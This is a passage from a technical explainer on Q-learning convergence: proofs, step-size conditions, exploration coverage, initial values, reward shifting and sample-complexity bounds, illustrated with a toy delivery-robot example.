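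Bounded rewards guarantee that a suitable σ² exists. If every reward lies between −R and R, and every entry starts between −RH and RH, where H = 1/(1−γ), then every target also lies between −RH and RH, because R + γRH = RH. The entries therefore never leave that range, so the noise stays bounded.

### The error bound shrinks in stages

The averaging result isn't enough by itself, because the mean of the target keeps moving as the rest of the table changes. Tsitsiklis deals with this by proving a series of ever tighter bounds.

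Suppose that, from some time on, no entry of the table is more than D from Q*. The mean of every target is then within γD of the optimal value. Now consider a single pair. Its error is at most the accumulated noise, which tends to zero, plus a remainder that starts at D and moves towards γD:

remainder ← (1 − α) × remainder + α × γD

Because the pair's step sizes have an infinite sum, the remaining error gets as close to γD as desired. With γ = 0.9, the pair's error eventually stays below 0.95D, where the margin above 0.9D allows for noise. There are finitely many pairs, so the whole table is eventually within 0.95D of Q*. The same argument then applies with 0.95D in place of D. After k stages the bound is 0.95ᵏD, which tends to zero.

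Each stage ends only when every pair has had enough further updates. If the agent neglects one pair, its entry in the table may still be wrong by D. That error can enter the targets of any pair that leads to the neglected state, and the bound for the whole table stops shrinking.

If the delivery robot's Q-values all start at zero, none can be wrong by more than 91.008. Waiting is certain to rank above proceeding once all errors are below 50. Each stage reduces the error bound by 5%, so this takes twelve stages, and the robot must drive at people again in every one. The bound is very pessimistic here, since a single collision with a step size of 0.5 puts proceeding far below waiting. But the proof has to cover every finite MDP, including those where a single outcome is misleading.

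### Watkins and Dayan's deck of cards

The original 1992 proof, which Watkins had outlined in his thesis, uses a stack of cards instead of these stages. He and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each step of its experience on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and step size. It stacks the cards in order, on top of a card that holds the initial table.

The deck defines a game. To take action a in state s, the player searches from the top for a card that records this pair. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and searches for the next match. If the player reaches the bottom card, they collect the pair's initial value and the game ends.

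Watkins and Dayan prove that the optimal action-values of this game are exactly the entries in the agent's Q-table. After the delivery robot's first three drives, for instance, the deck holds three cards for driving in W. If the coin lands heads on the top card, the game is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.975 = 1.878, since 0.975 is the value of the game with the two cards below. If it lands tails, the player is left with those two cards, worth 0.975. The average is 1.426, the robot's estimate after step 3.

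As the deck grows, the average rewards and transition frequencies in the game converge to those of the real environment, so the game's optimal values converge to Q*. If the agent has never tried a state-action pair, the deck contains no card for it, so the player goes straight to the bottom and collects the initial value.

Soon after this proof appeared, Tsitsiklis and, independently, Jaakkola and colleagues worked out their own. Both treated Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements that began with Robbins and Monro. They had to extend the theory because its classical proofs show that a smooth measure of error, such as the sum of squared errors, falls on average, whereas the Bellman operator is only guaranteed to shrink the largest single error. Jaakkola and colleagues adapted a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956,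 and Tsitsiklis built on earlier work about parallel computers that update different entries at different times.

Tsitsiklis also found a gap in the 1992 proof, which implicitly assumes that the step sizes are fixed in advance, including the zeros for state-action pairs the agent isn't updating. This excludes agents that choose actions using what they have learned so far, as almost all Q-learning agents do. His own proof allows such choices and also covers unbounded rewards with finite variance.

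### What happens when a condition fails

Step sizes of the form 1/nʷ, where n is the number of times a state-action pair has been updated, meet both conditions on sums when w is above 1/2 and at most 1. The step sizes have a finite sum if w is above 1, and their squares have an infinite sum if w is 1/2 or less. *Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning* (2026) lists these polynomial step sizes as one of three standard choices, along with constant step sizes and a rescaled version of 1/n.

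Step sizes that shrink too fast can leave the estimates permanently wrong. If the nth update of each pair uses a step size of 1/(n+1)², the weight left on the initial value is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which tends to 1/2. Every target for proceeding in P lies between −100 and −91, so an estimate that starts at 0 ends between −50 and −45.5, even after infinitely many collisions. The error for driving is proportionally larger. If nobody ever steps into the path, Q(W,drive) settles at about 0.63 instead of 10, because its targets depend on the same estimate and also stay low.

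A constant step size has the opposite problem. The influence of the initial value fades, but each new sample gets the same weight, so the noise never averages out. Suppose that when the robot proceeds in P, the person jumps aside 95% of the time and the robot earns 1, but 5% of the time it hits them and receives −100. The average reward for proceeding is −4.05. Both actions lead to W, so the comparison depends only on the immediate rewards, and waiting is better.

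With α = 0.5, a collision typically lowers the estimated reward for proceeding to about −50. Each harmless pass then halves the gap between the estimate and 1, so the estimate is positive again after six in a row. The probability that any six consecutive passes are all harmless is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the robot keeps trying both actions, its greedy policy at a random moment late in training is therefore more likely than not to drive at people, and further training doesn't change this.

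A smaller constant step size reduces the problem. With α = 0.01, the estimate fluctuates around −4.05 with a standard deviation of about 1.6 and is rarely positive. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a small enough constant step size and a long enough run bring every entry within any chosen tolerance of Q*, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The step size in the theorem is tolerance²/(4096 H³L), where L is a logarithmic factor. With H = 10 and a tolerance of 1, that is less than one four-millionth. Step sizes from such bounds are usually much smaller than necessary, but the table still only gets close to Q* and doesn't converge to it.

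Suppose the robot learns with suitable step sizes but never tries proceeding in P. If the table starts at 0, that entry stays at 0 instead of falling to −91.008. The other two entries converge correctly, and the greedy policy waits because 0 happens to be lower than 8.992. If the table starts at 20, the entry stays at 20 and the greedy policy drives at people. This also raises the entries that the robot updates infinitely often. Because P appears to be worth 20, Q(W,drive) converges to 10.089 and Q(P,wait) to 9.080, both slightly too high.

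Convergence also depends on the discount. With γ = 1 and nobody in the path, the robot's total reward has no limit, so each drive raises Q(W,drive) by 0.5 and the value never settles. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to γ = 1 for tasks that are certain to end, whatever the agent does. Tsitsiklis extends it further, to some tasks that the agent could prolong indefinitely, but only by accumulating unlimited negative reward.

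### A proof checked by computer

Convergence proofs of this type are easy to get wrong. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) cites a peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm whose erratum shows that one of its main results was entirely wrong, and says experts know of other, unpublished gaps. Zhang therefore wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every inference.

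*Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) had already given a machine-checked proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, the result that Jaakkola and colleagues adapted. Zhang argues that this left a gap. In the early versions of Q-learning, the step size depends on how many times the agent has tried a particular state-action pair. Practitioners rarely keep such counts and usually let the step size depend on the total number of steps. A proof for their version has to show that the step sizes at each pair's own visits still add up to infinity. This can fail, for example, for a pair visited only at times 2, 4, 8 and so on.

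Zhang's theorem avoids the problem by assuming a fixed behaviour policy under which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other without being locked into a cycle of fixed length. In the long run, the agent then visits every pair on a positive fraction of steps. If the robot visits a pair once in 2,000 steps on average and the step size is 1/t, the sum of the step sizes used for that pair grows about 2,000 times more slowly than the sum over all steps, but it still grows without limit.

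The machine-checked theorem uses step sizes of 1/(t+2)ᵛ, with v strictly between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes this narrow range to the method of proof and notes that an ordinary written proof already covers v = 1. Machine checking required detail that written proofs leave out. For example, one identity about conditional expectations, which a human reader would accept at once, took about 1,000 lines of code, a tenth of the project.

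### Behaviour that changes during learning

The machine-checked proof doesn't cover a behaviour policy that changes as the agent learns, and Zhang expects that extending it to such a policy will require major changes. Tsitsiklis's theorem allows a changing policy, but only by assuming that the step sizes for each state-action pair have an infinite sum, which implies that the agent updates every pair infinitely often. More recently, researchers have tried to derive that condition from the environment and the way the agent explores.

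Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, study an agent that usually favours actions with high current Q-values but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. They bound its expected error after any number of steps, using a constant step size. Earlier bounds for changing policies assumed that every policy the agent might use kept it moving through all the states. Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy does so, even if the agent never uses it. Under that assumption, the agent keeps visiting all the states because its random choices give every action a minimum probability in each state. Their analysis requires the preference for high-valued actions to change smoothly with the Q-values, so it doesn't cover the ordinary ε-greedy rule, which switches abruptly when two estimates change order.

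If the random choices become rarer as training goes on, the agent tries some pairs less and less often. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, prove that the table still converges to Q* with probability 1 if exploration fades slowly enough. The average effect of a step on a pair is proportional to how often the agent tries that pair, so how fast the largest error shrinks depends on the minimum visit frequency μ_min, the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited pair. As μ_min approaches zero, each step shrinks the error less on average, and the proof has to show that the total shrinkage still outweighs the noise.

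Nanda and Chen also argue that their assumption about the environment is necessary even for eventual convergence. If an agent follows one unbroken path and enters a part of the environment that it can't leave, it never again updates the state-action pairs outside that part. Watkins and Dayan's theorem doesn't need this assumption because it allows the designer to put the agent back in any state between steps. That is possible in a simulator, but often not with a robot on a real street.

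## What "every state and action" requires, and what the table holds where it fails

Premise 2 of the alignment argument is that training updates every state-action pair infinitely often. People often shorten this to "the agent explores enough", which is vague. Zhaikhan and Sayed (2023) remark in *Graph Exploration for Effective Multi-agent Q-Learning* that no clear measure of "sufficient exploration" exists. A popular substitute is regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not acting optimally. But an agent can have low regret and still have learned nothing about a rare state, so a bound on regret doesn't establish premise 2. The convergence theorem sets a definite standard, though it is easy to confuse with weaker and stronger ones.

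### Four degrees of coverage

In the delivery robot's world, the pair that matters most is "proceed" in P, the state with a person in the path. The robot could cover this pair to four different degrees:

| What the robot does in P during training | Coverage of "proceed" | Long-run entry for "proceed" |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | Reachable, never visited | The initial value |
| Proceeds once | Visited once | A mix of the initial value and one outcome |
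| Proceeds at encounters 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | Visited infinitely often, at a frequency that falls to zero | Q*, if the step size depends on the number of tries |
| Proceeds at one encounter in twenty | Visited at a positive long-run frequency | Q*, even with a step size of 1/t at time t |

Reachability is a property of the environment, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot ever tries a given action. A robot that always waits could proceed at any encounter, but it never updates the entry for proceeding. Because it visits P repeatedly, a designer who counts visits to states rather than state-action pairs won't notice the missing updates.

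A single visit is enough only if the outcome is always the same. If proceeding hits the person 5% of the time and otherwise earns 1, as in the example with a constant step size, waiting is still better. But a robot that proceeds once has a 95% chance of hitting nobody, after which proceeding looks better. Even after ten tries, there is a 60% chance it has hit nobody.

An agent can't make up for missing visits to a state by replaying old experience. Watkins and Dayan note that an agent can store its steps and reuse them, and that doing so without limit amounts to finding the best actions for the sample it has observed. If that sample contains only one visit to a dangerous state, and the visit happened to be harmless, replaying it a million times moves the table's estimate closer to the wrong value.

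The theorem requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, with step sizes that add up to infinity. A pair's long-run visit frequency can be zero, and *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) points out that the visits may come in any order. The paper's own analysis makes the stronger assumption that each updated pair is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Assumptions like this make it easier to bound the speed of learning, but results that rely on them don't cover an agent whose exploration fades away.

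Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, argues in his teaching notes that the requirement of infinitely many visits is less of a problem than it sounds, because the greedy policy is usually optimal long before the Q-values converge. This is a good reason to accept a large finite number of tries, but it doesn't help with a state-action pair that the agent has never tried.

### Random choices that fade slowly enough

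The simplest way to produce coverage is ε-greedy choice. With an exploration rate ε of 0.1, the robot picks one of its two actions at random in one encounter in ten, so it proceeds at random in one in twenty. Continuing to explore this way satisfies the theorem's coverage requirement, but it also means the robot never stops driving at people. If the designer sets ε to zero, the robot always takes the action with the highest current Q-value, and Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge to Q*.

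Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe a class of behaviour policies between these extremes. They call a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", if the agent tries each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and its behaviour becomes greedy in the limit. A Q-learner with such a policy learns the optimal values, and its behaviour also becomes optimal.

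One GLIE policy uses ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If m actions are available, each has a probability of at least c/(mn) at the nth visit. This bound shrinks to zero, but its sum over all visits is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. The Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum occur infinitely often. The agent's choices aren't independent, because each one changes the Q-values that influence the next, so Singh and colleagues use an extended version that allows for this. With ε = c/n², the sum would be finite, and the agent would make only finitely many random choices.

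This argument covers every action in the states that the agent keeps visiting. To cover every state, Singh and colleagues assume that the environment is communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose that the agent kept visiting some states forever but eventually stopped visiting the rest. In a communicating environment, some action in one of the states it keeps visiting has a positive probability of leading to a state it stopped visiting. The agent takes this action infinitely often, and the probability is the same each time, so it enters that state infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it stopped. This argument fails if the environment has a trap, a set of states that the agent can't leave.

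Exploration can continue forever and still be extremely sparse. With c = 1/2, a robot that already ranks waiting highest tries proceeding an average of between three and four times in its first million encounters, compared with 50,000 times with a constant ε of 0.1.

With a step size of 1/t at time t and exploration this sparse, the step sizes for "proceed" have a finite sum. The nth encounter comes at about step 1,000n, where the step size is about 1/(1,000n) and the probability of an exploratory "proceed" is 1/(4n). The expected sum over an infinite run is therefore about 0.0004, so the robot drives at people infinitely often but learns almost nothing from it. Basing step sizes on how many times each state-action pair has been tried avoids this.

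### Optimistic initial values

An agent can also explore without choosing actions at random. If every entry in the table starts above its true value, trying an action tends to lower that action's entry. The actions the agent has neglected eventually rank highest, and a greedy agent then tries them.

Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, work out how high the initial values must be if the designer wants each action tried at least T times. They assume that no reward is negative, and write V_max for the largest possible return. If the nth try of a pair uses a step size of 1/(n+1), the weight left on the initial value after T tries is 1/(T+1). An initial value of (T+1) × V_max therefore keeps the entry at or above V_max for the first T tries, whatever the outcomes. No true value is higher than V_max, so an action tried fewer than T times still looks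 at least as good as any action could be.

They prove that if T is large enough, then with high probability every state-action pair that the agent keeps trying forever is close to optimal. The designer chooses both the probability and the tolerance. The agent may stop trying bad actions after finitely many attempts, so their table entries need not converge.

This shows that premise 2 is stronger than the alignment argument needs. Watkins and Dayan argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less than infinite coverage, but finite coverage is enough for a designer who accepts a small probability of failure and a slightly suboptimal policy. She still can't omit the harmful actions from that coverage. An optimistic robot, for example, has to drive at people until the entry for "proceed" falls below the entry for "wait".

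Optimistic initial values make the most difference where rewards are rare. If the only reward lies at the end of a maze and the table starts at zero, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so nothing in the table can guide it there. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, reports that the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions when initial values are too low, but grows only polynomially when they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that such problems become tractable for Q-learning if the designer either changes the initial values or penalises the agent for every action it takes.

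### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

The effect of optimistic initial values wears off as the agent updates them, but a bonus can keep exploration going. In incremental Q-learning, Even-Dar and Mansour's second algorithm, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of Q-value and bonus. An action's bonus grows each time the agent visits the state and picks a different action, and returns to zero when the agent picks that action. The increments get smaller the more often the agent has tried the action, so the gaps between tries get longer. The agent still tries every action infinitely many times, but the frequency of suboptimal actions tends to zero.

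For the delivery robot, waiting is worth 100 more than proceeding. If the bonus for proceeding grows by 1/i per encounter after the robot has proceeded i times, the robot waits about 100i times before it proceeds again. It proceeds about 140 times in the first million encounters. The Q-values, not chance, determine when it proceeds, so an engineer who knew the table could predict each collision.

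This bonus affects only the choice of action. Other methods add the bonus to the reward, but then the agent has to visit a pair before it can receive the bonus for it, as Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. Optimistic initial values make a pair attractive before the first visit. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) note in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* that a novelty bonus does not depend on the task's rewards, so the agent may spend its time on irrelevant novelties.

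Zhaikhan and Sayed avoid counting visits by using several agents, each in its own copy of the environment. The agents start with different random tables and share their estimates with their neighbours. The bonus for a state-action pair is the standard deviation of the neighbouring estimates. Estimates for an untried pair differ widely because they are still the random initial values, and the differences shrink as the agents gain experience. Zhaikhan and Sayed prove that this method produces infinitely many visits to every pair if every state can be reached from every other. The proof uses an exact formula for the exploration rate, but the formula contains an expected value that the working algorithm has to approximate.

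All these methods produce coverage by making the agent take actions that look bad or that it knows nothing about. A designer who won't let a robot drive at people can't use them to cover "proceed" in P, so the table entry for that pair keeps the initial value she gave it.

### What the rest of the table converges to

Suppose that training updates some pairs infinitely often, with suitable step sizes, and never updates the others. The table still converges, but to the solution of a different set of equations. Every covered pair satisfies the usual Bellman optimality equation, and every uncovered pair satisfies a much simpler one:

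Q(s,a) = initial value of (s,a)

The maximum in the Bellman equation runs over all actions in the next state, including those the agent has never tried. The initial table values for untried actions can therefore affect the learned values of state-action pairs the agent does try.

These equations have exactly one solution, by the same argument as for the Bellman equation alone. The convergence proof then shows that the table converges to this solution instead of Q*. If the agent tried a state-action pair a few times and then stopped, the entry left by the last try replaces the initial value in the equations.

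The resulting table holds the exact action values for an imaginary environment in which taking an uncovered action ends the run and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value. The real environment's reward for an uncovered state-action pair does not affect any entry in the table.

How much harm this does depends on how actions are chosen during training. A greedy agent can't neglect an action with a high initial value for long, because it takes the action that ranks highest. Only actions whose entries are too low stay neglected. Even-Dar and Mansour use this in their proof by deleting the pairs that the agent stops trying and applying the ordinary convergence theorem to the environment that remains. The main risk for a greedy agent is therefore that it never tries a good action because the action's entry is too low.

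The opposite error can persist if something other than the agent's own table chooses the actions. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from any source of data. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* mentions records from an existing system as one possibility. A human operator might also take over whenever a person appears. In both cases, an action can have the highest value in its state throughout training even though the agent never takes it.

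### A robot trained on a careful driver's records

Suppose that the designer trains the delivery robot on an unlimited supply of records from a human driver who always waits in P. She starts every entry at 10, which is the return from earning 1 at every step and so looks like a reasonable guess. Training never updates Q(P,proceed), which stays at 10. The other two entries converge to the solution of:

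Q(P,wait) = 0.9 V(W)

V(W) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.999 V(W) + 0.001 × 10] = 1.009 + 0.8991 V(W)

The second equation holds if the highest value in P is the 10 for proceeding. It gives V(W) = 1.009/0.1009 = 10, and so Q(P,wait) = 9, which is below 10, as required. The correct values are 9.991 and 8.992, so both covered entries are accurate to within 0.01. But the greedy choice in P is to proceed, so when the designer lets the robot drive itself, it hits the first person it meets.

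Any initial value above 8.992 has this effect, and any value below it makes the robot wait. The ethical penalty of −100 makes waiting optimal in theory, but it has no effect here because the robot has never broken the norm, so no update includes the penalty. The designer could raise it to a million and get the same table.

The error in V(W) is small because the robot rarely reaches P. In other environments, this kind of error can change what the agent does even in states that training covers thoroughly. Suppose that in W the robot can choose between a quiet street, where a person steps into the path once in a thousand steps, and a crowded one, where this happens once in ten. Both streets give a reward of 1 per step, and the records contain plenty of driving on each. The optimal values are 9.991 for the quiet street and 9.902 for the crowded one, because the robot has to wait one step at each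 encounter. If Q(P,proceed) stays at an initial value of 20, the entries converge to 14.27 for the quiet street and 14.74 for the crowded one. The robot then chooses the crowded street because it leads more often to P, where the value of proceeding is overestimated.

One response is to start the table at low values. Another is to exclude untried actions from the maximum, as some methods do to learn about dangerous states without entering them.

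### Subtracting 1 from every reward

A designer may set the initial values without realizing it. Suppose she starts the table at zero, again uses the careful driver's records, and subtracts 1 from every reward, perhaps to account for the robot's running costs. Because the task never ends, this constant shift doesn't change the optimal policy.

The rewards are now 0 for driving, −1 for waiting and −101 for proceeding. Q(W,drive) starts at zero and stays there. The first time the driver waits, the target is −1, so the entry for waiting drops below zero. The untried "proceed" is still at zero and becomes the greedy choice. Under the original rewards, the first wait has a positive target, so the entry for waiting rises above the entry for "proceed".

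| Rewards | Initial value | Q(W,drive) | Q(P,wait) | Q(P,proceed) | Greedy choice in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9.991 | 8.992 | 0 | wait |
| Original | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | proceed |
| 1 lower | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | proceed |

In the last row, every entry is exactly 10 lower than in the row above. Wiewiora's theorem on potential-based shaping explains why. Potential-based shaping guides an agent with extra rewards that don't change which policy is optimal. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Wiewiora proves that a Q-learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial values are higher by Φ(s), if both have the same experience. If the potential is 10 in every state and γ is 0.9, the extra reward is 9 − 10 = −1, so subtracting 1 from every reward produces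 the same updates as raising every initial value by 10.

The proof is by induction. Both agents start with no accumulated changes to their Q-values. If their accumulated changes are equal before a step, they are also equal after it, because the extra reward in one agent's update matches the difference that the initial values make in the other's. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s) in state s. Since this difference is the same for every action, the agents behave identically under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values, such as greedy or ε-greedy choice.

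Sun and colleagues extend the idea from tables to neural networks. Subtracting a constant from the rewards makes unfamiliar actions attractive, and adding a constant does the opposite. In their maze experiment, where the agent earned a reward only at the goal, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a bonus based on visit counts did. For learning from fixed records, they recommend a positive shift, so that the agent avoids actions missing from the data. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies shifting to an agent that adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs.

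Designers also shift rewards for unrelated reasons, as Rigley and colleagues did to stop their drone from circling. If a table starts at zero, a shift like this makes every untried action look better.

An upward shift has its own danger when the agent chooses its own actions. Suppose the designer adds 20 to every reward and the robot learns greedily from a table of zeros. The reward is now 21 for driving, 20 for waiting and −80 for proceeding. At the first encounter, the two actions in P are tied at zero, and the robot happens to proceed. It receives −80 but is soon receiving 21 per step again, so in a typical run the entry for proceeding becomes positive. Because the entry for waiting is still zero, the robot drives at people at every encounter from then on. With suitable step sizes, the entry for proceeding settles at about 108. The true value of waiting is 100 higher than that, but the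 robot doesn't learn this because it never tries waiting.

Some initial values speed up learning because they leave much of the table untouched. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies shaping on a 25×25 grid, using each state's optimal value as its potential. After shaping, the best action in each state has a value of zero and every other action has a negative value. Learning is fastest when the initial value is slightly below zero. Trying an optimal action once then raises its entry above all the others, so a greedy agent has no reason to test the rest. This is efficient if the designer only wants the best action, but the entries for the other actions contain almost no information about their consequences.

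### The same score from different tables

In the example with the careful driver, the designer can't find the problem from the average reward during training. The driver chooses every action, so the average is 0.999 per step whether the table starts at 0 or at 10. Once the robot drives itself, it has collisions if the table started at 10, but more than a third of thousand-step tests never reach P.

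The table that started at 0 is harder to fault, because the robot waits at every encounter and earns the highest possible score. It waits only because its untouched entry for proceeding happens to be lower than its entry for waiting, but an observer would naturally conclude that it has learned not to drive at people. If the designer later adds a penalty of 1 per step and continues training on the careful driver's records, the entry for waiting falls to −1. The entry for proceeding stays at 0, so the robot starts to drive at people, even though the penalty for a collision relative to waiting has not changed.

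Humphrys gives an example in which the unknown state is a good one. A very high reward lies in state z, which the agent can reach only by taking one particular action in x and then another in y, each of which succeeds 1% of the time. In any reasonable amount of time, the agent learns to collect smaller rewards available elsewhere and appears to have done well. Its score doesn't show what it has missed, because the score includes only rewards from states it has visited.

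In a small table, a record of visits resolves this uncertainty. Humphrys suggests picturing a map of the step sizes. Each pair starts with a step size of 1, which falls to 1/n as the agent tries it, so any pair still at 1 has never had an update. On the careful driver's map, "proceed" in P would stand out. The designer can see from the map which numbers are her own guesses, but to replace them she needs experience of those pairs or another source of information about them.

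## How long rarely visited states take to learn

Premise 3 of the alignment argument is that training lasts long enough for the right action to rank highest in every state. The convergence theorem describes the limit of infinitely many steps, but every training run stops. As Chen and colleagues note, such results give limited guidance on how much data an agent needs. Finite-time bounds give a number of steps after which every entry in the table is probably within a chosen tolerance of Q*. That number depends on how often the agent visits its least-visited state-action pair.

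### Visit frequency and hitting time

Most finite-time bounds assume a fixed behaviour policy that can take the agent from any state-action pair to any other. The minimum visit frequency μ_min is then the long-run share of steps the agent spends on its least visited pair. Suppose the delivery robot explores with ε = 0.1 and already ranks waiting highest in P. It is in P about once in 1,000 steps and proceeds there 5% of the time, so it tries "proceed" in P about once in 20,000 steps. This is its least visited pair, so μ_min is about 1/20,000.

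The hitting time of a pair is the number of steps the agent takes to reach it for the first time. For "proceed", the expected hitting time from W is also about 20,000 steps, but a pair with a high visit frequency can still have a long hitting time. Suppose a robot works in one of two buildings and moves to the other with a probability of one in a million per step. In the long run, it spends half its time in each building, so every pair may have a high visit frequency. But it takes a million steps on average to reach the second building, and the robot has a 90% chance of not getting there in a run of 100,000 steps.

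### Bounds on the number of steps

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, bound the number of steps in terms of μ_min and the mixing time, which is roughly how long the agent takes to "forget" where it started. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) improves the main term. In *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, Yang Peng replaces the term that contains the mixing time with the largest expected hitting time between any two pairs. All three bounds assume a constant step size and rewards between 0 and 1, and they leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

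| Source | Sufficient number of steps |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | H⁵/(μ_min × tolerance²) + H × mixing time/μ_min |
| *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* | H⁴/(μ_min × tolerance²) + H × mixing time/μ_min |
| *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* | H⁴/(μ_min × tolerance²) + largest expected hitting time |

The first term is the time the agent needs to average out the noise in its targets. In Peng's proof, the step size has to be about tolerance²/H³ to keep this noise below the tolerance. Each visit to a pair then reduces its error by a fraction of roughly the step size divided by H. In the earlier example, this fraction was 5% per drive with a step size of 0.5. A pair therefore needs about H × H³/tolerance² = H⁴/tolerance² visits. Dividing by μ_min converts visits to the rarest pair into steps.

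Halving the visit frequency of the rarest pair doubles this term, because the pair still needs the same number of visits. Halving the tolerance quadruples it. An earlier bound by Qu and Wierman had μ_min² in the denominator, so halving the frequency would have quadrupled the number of steps. Li and colleagues removed the extra factor with a better proof for the same algorithm.

The second term covers the steps needed to get started, and it doesn't depend on the tolerance. Peng measures the hitting times along the agent's path in reverse, but for the delivery robot this gives the same numbers. The mixing time can be a poor guide to how many steps getting started takes. In one of Peng's examples, an agent moves back and forth between two states and only rarely stays where it is. As staying becomes rarer, the mixing time grows without limit, because the agent's position continues to depend on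 where it started, but the largest expected hitting time remains at four steps.

Peng's bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer has to rescale the delivery robot's rewards, which run from −100 to 1. Waiting ranks above proceeding once both errors are below 50, or 0.495 after rescaling. With H = 10, the first term is about 800 million steps, or 26 years at one step per second, and the constants in the proof multiply this by more than 30,000. The second term is about 20,000 steps.

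The first term is far too pessimistic here, because every collision has the same result and the learner needs only one to rank waiting first. The term must also hold for the worst environment with the same H and μ_min, where outcomes are noisy and errors spread from state to state. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* gives a four-state environment in which ordinary Q-learning with a constant step size cannot avoid the dependence on H⁴, at least for very long runs. Li and colleagues reduce it to H³ with a variant that uses less noisy targets, but their bound for that variant still contains the factor 1/μ_min.

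The designer usually doesn't know μ_min or the hitting times. Peng gives a rule for choosing the step size without them. The agent spends half its steps counting visits, then restarts from a table of zeros with a step size based on the lowest count. The designer still can't calculate how long to train, because the number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy depends on the same unknown quantities.

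She might instead hope to put error bars on the Q-values. Liu (2025) takes a step towards this in *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning*, proving that the average error over a run, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Liu measures the quality of exploration by the minimum visit frequency, μ_min. The simplest form of the result applies after (H/μ_min)¹² steps, which is about 4 × 10⁶³ for the delivery robot.

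### Pairs the agent has not reached

An agent can't learn about a state-action pair it hasn't tried, whatever the step size. Peng derives a lower bound from this, using an environment with two states and two actions in each. Every action gives a reward of 1, and both actions have the same probability of moving the agent to the other state. The behaviour policy chooses one of the two actions less often than the other.

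Every optimal action-value in this environment is H, and the table starts at zero. Until the agent has tried all four pairs, at least one entry is still zero, so the largest error is H, exactly as it was at the start. The agent may miss a pair because it never leaves the first state, or because it never picks the rarer action. Peng adjusts the two probabilities to produce any largest expected hitting time h that is at least 1/μ_min, and shows that the chance of missing a pair for T steps is at least e^(−8T/h). To bring the largest error below H with a failure probability of at most δ, the agent therefore needs

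T ≥ (h/8) log(1/δ)

steps, where log is the natural logarithm. With h = 20,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 11,500 steps. The real requirement can be several times higher, because the 8 comes from covering both cases with one simple formula.

This result is about the accuracy of the Q-table. In Peng's environment all actions are equally good, so the greedy policy is optimal from the start, even while an entry is wrong by H. But the agent would have the same table if the state-action pair it had not visited had a large penalty.

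After n encounters, the probability that the delivery robot hasn't tried proceeding is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 1% after 90 encounters, or about 90,000 steps. Lowering ε to 0.01 increases that to about 920,000 steps.

One try is enough only if proceeding always hits the person. In the version where people jump aside 95% of the time, the robot hits somebody in one encounter in 400, and it needs about 1.8 million steps to have a 99% chance of at least one collision. Collisions are very rare because meeting a person, choosing to proceed and hitting them are each moderately rare, and their probabilities multiply.

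A state can be hard to reach even in a small environment, because the probabilities of the steps leading to it multiply. In a chain of twenty states, suppose each state has two actions, one that leads to the next state and one that leads back to the start. The table has only 40 entries, but an agent that chooses at random makes twenty correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts, so it needs about 2.1 million steps on average to get through the chain.

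An ε-greedy agent can be much slower. If each wrong action earns a small reward, the agent soon ranks those actions highest, and with ε = 0.1 it picks the right action only 5% of the time. It then completes the chain about once in 10²⁶ attempts. An agent that already ranks the right actions highest completes it in 36% of attempts. How often the agent reaches the last state therefore depends on what it has already learned.

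Random exploration causes most of this delay, and optimistic initial values would greatly reduce it in a deterministic environment like this one. But they wouldn't bring the delivery robot to P any sooner, because people step into its path at random, whatever the robot does.

### Errors that are too high

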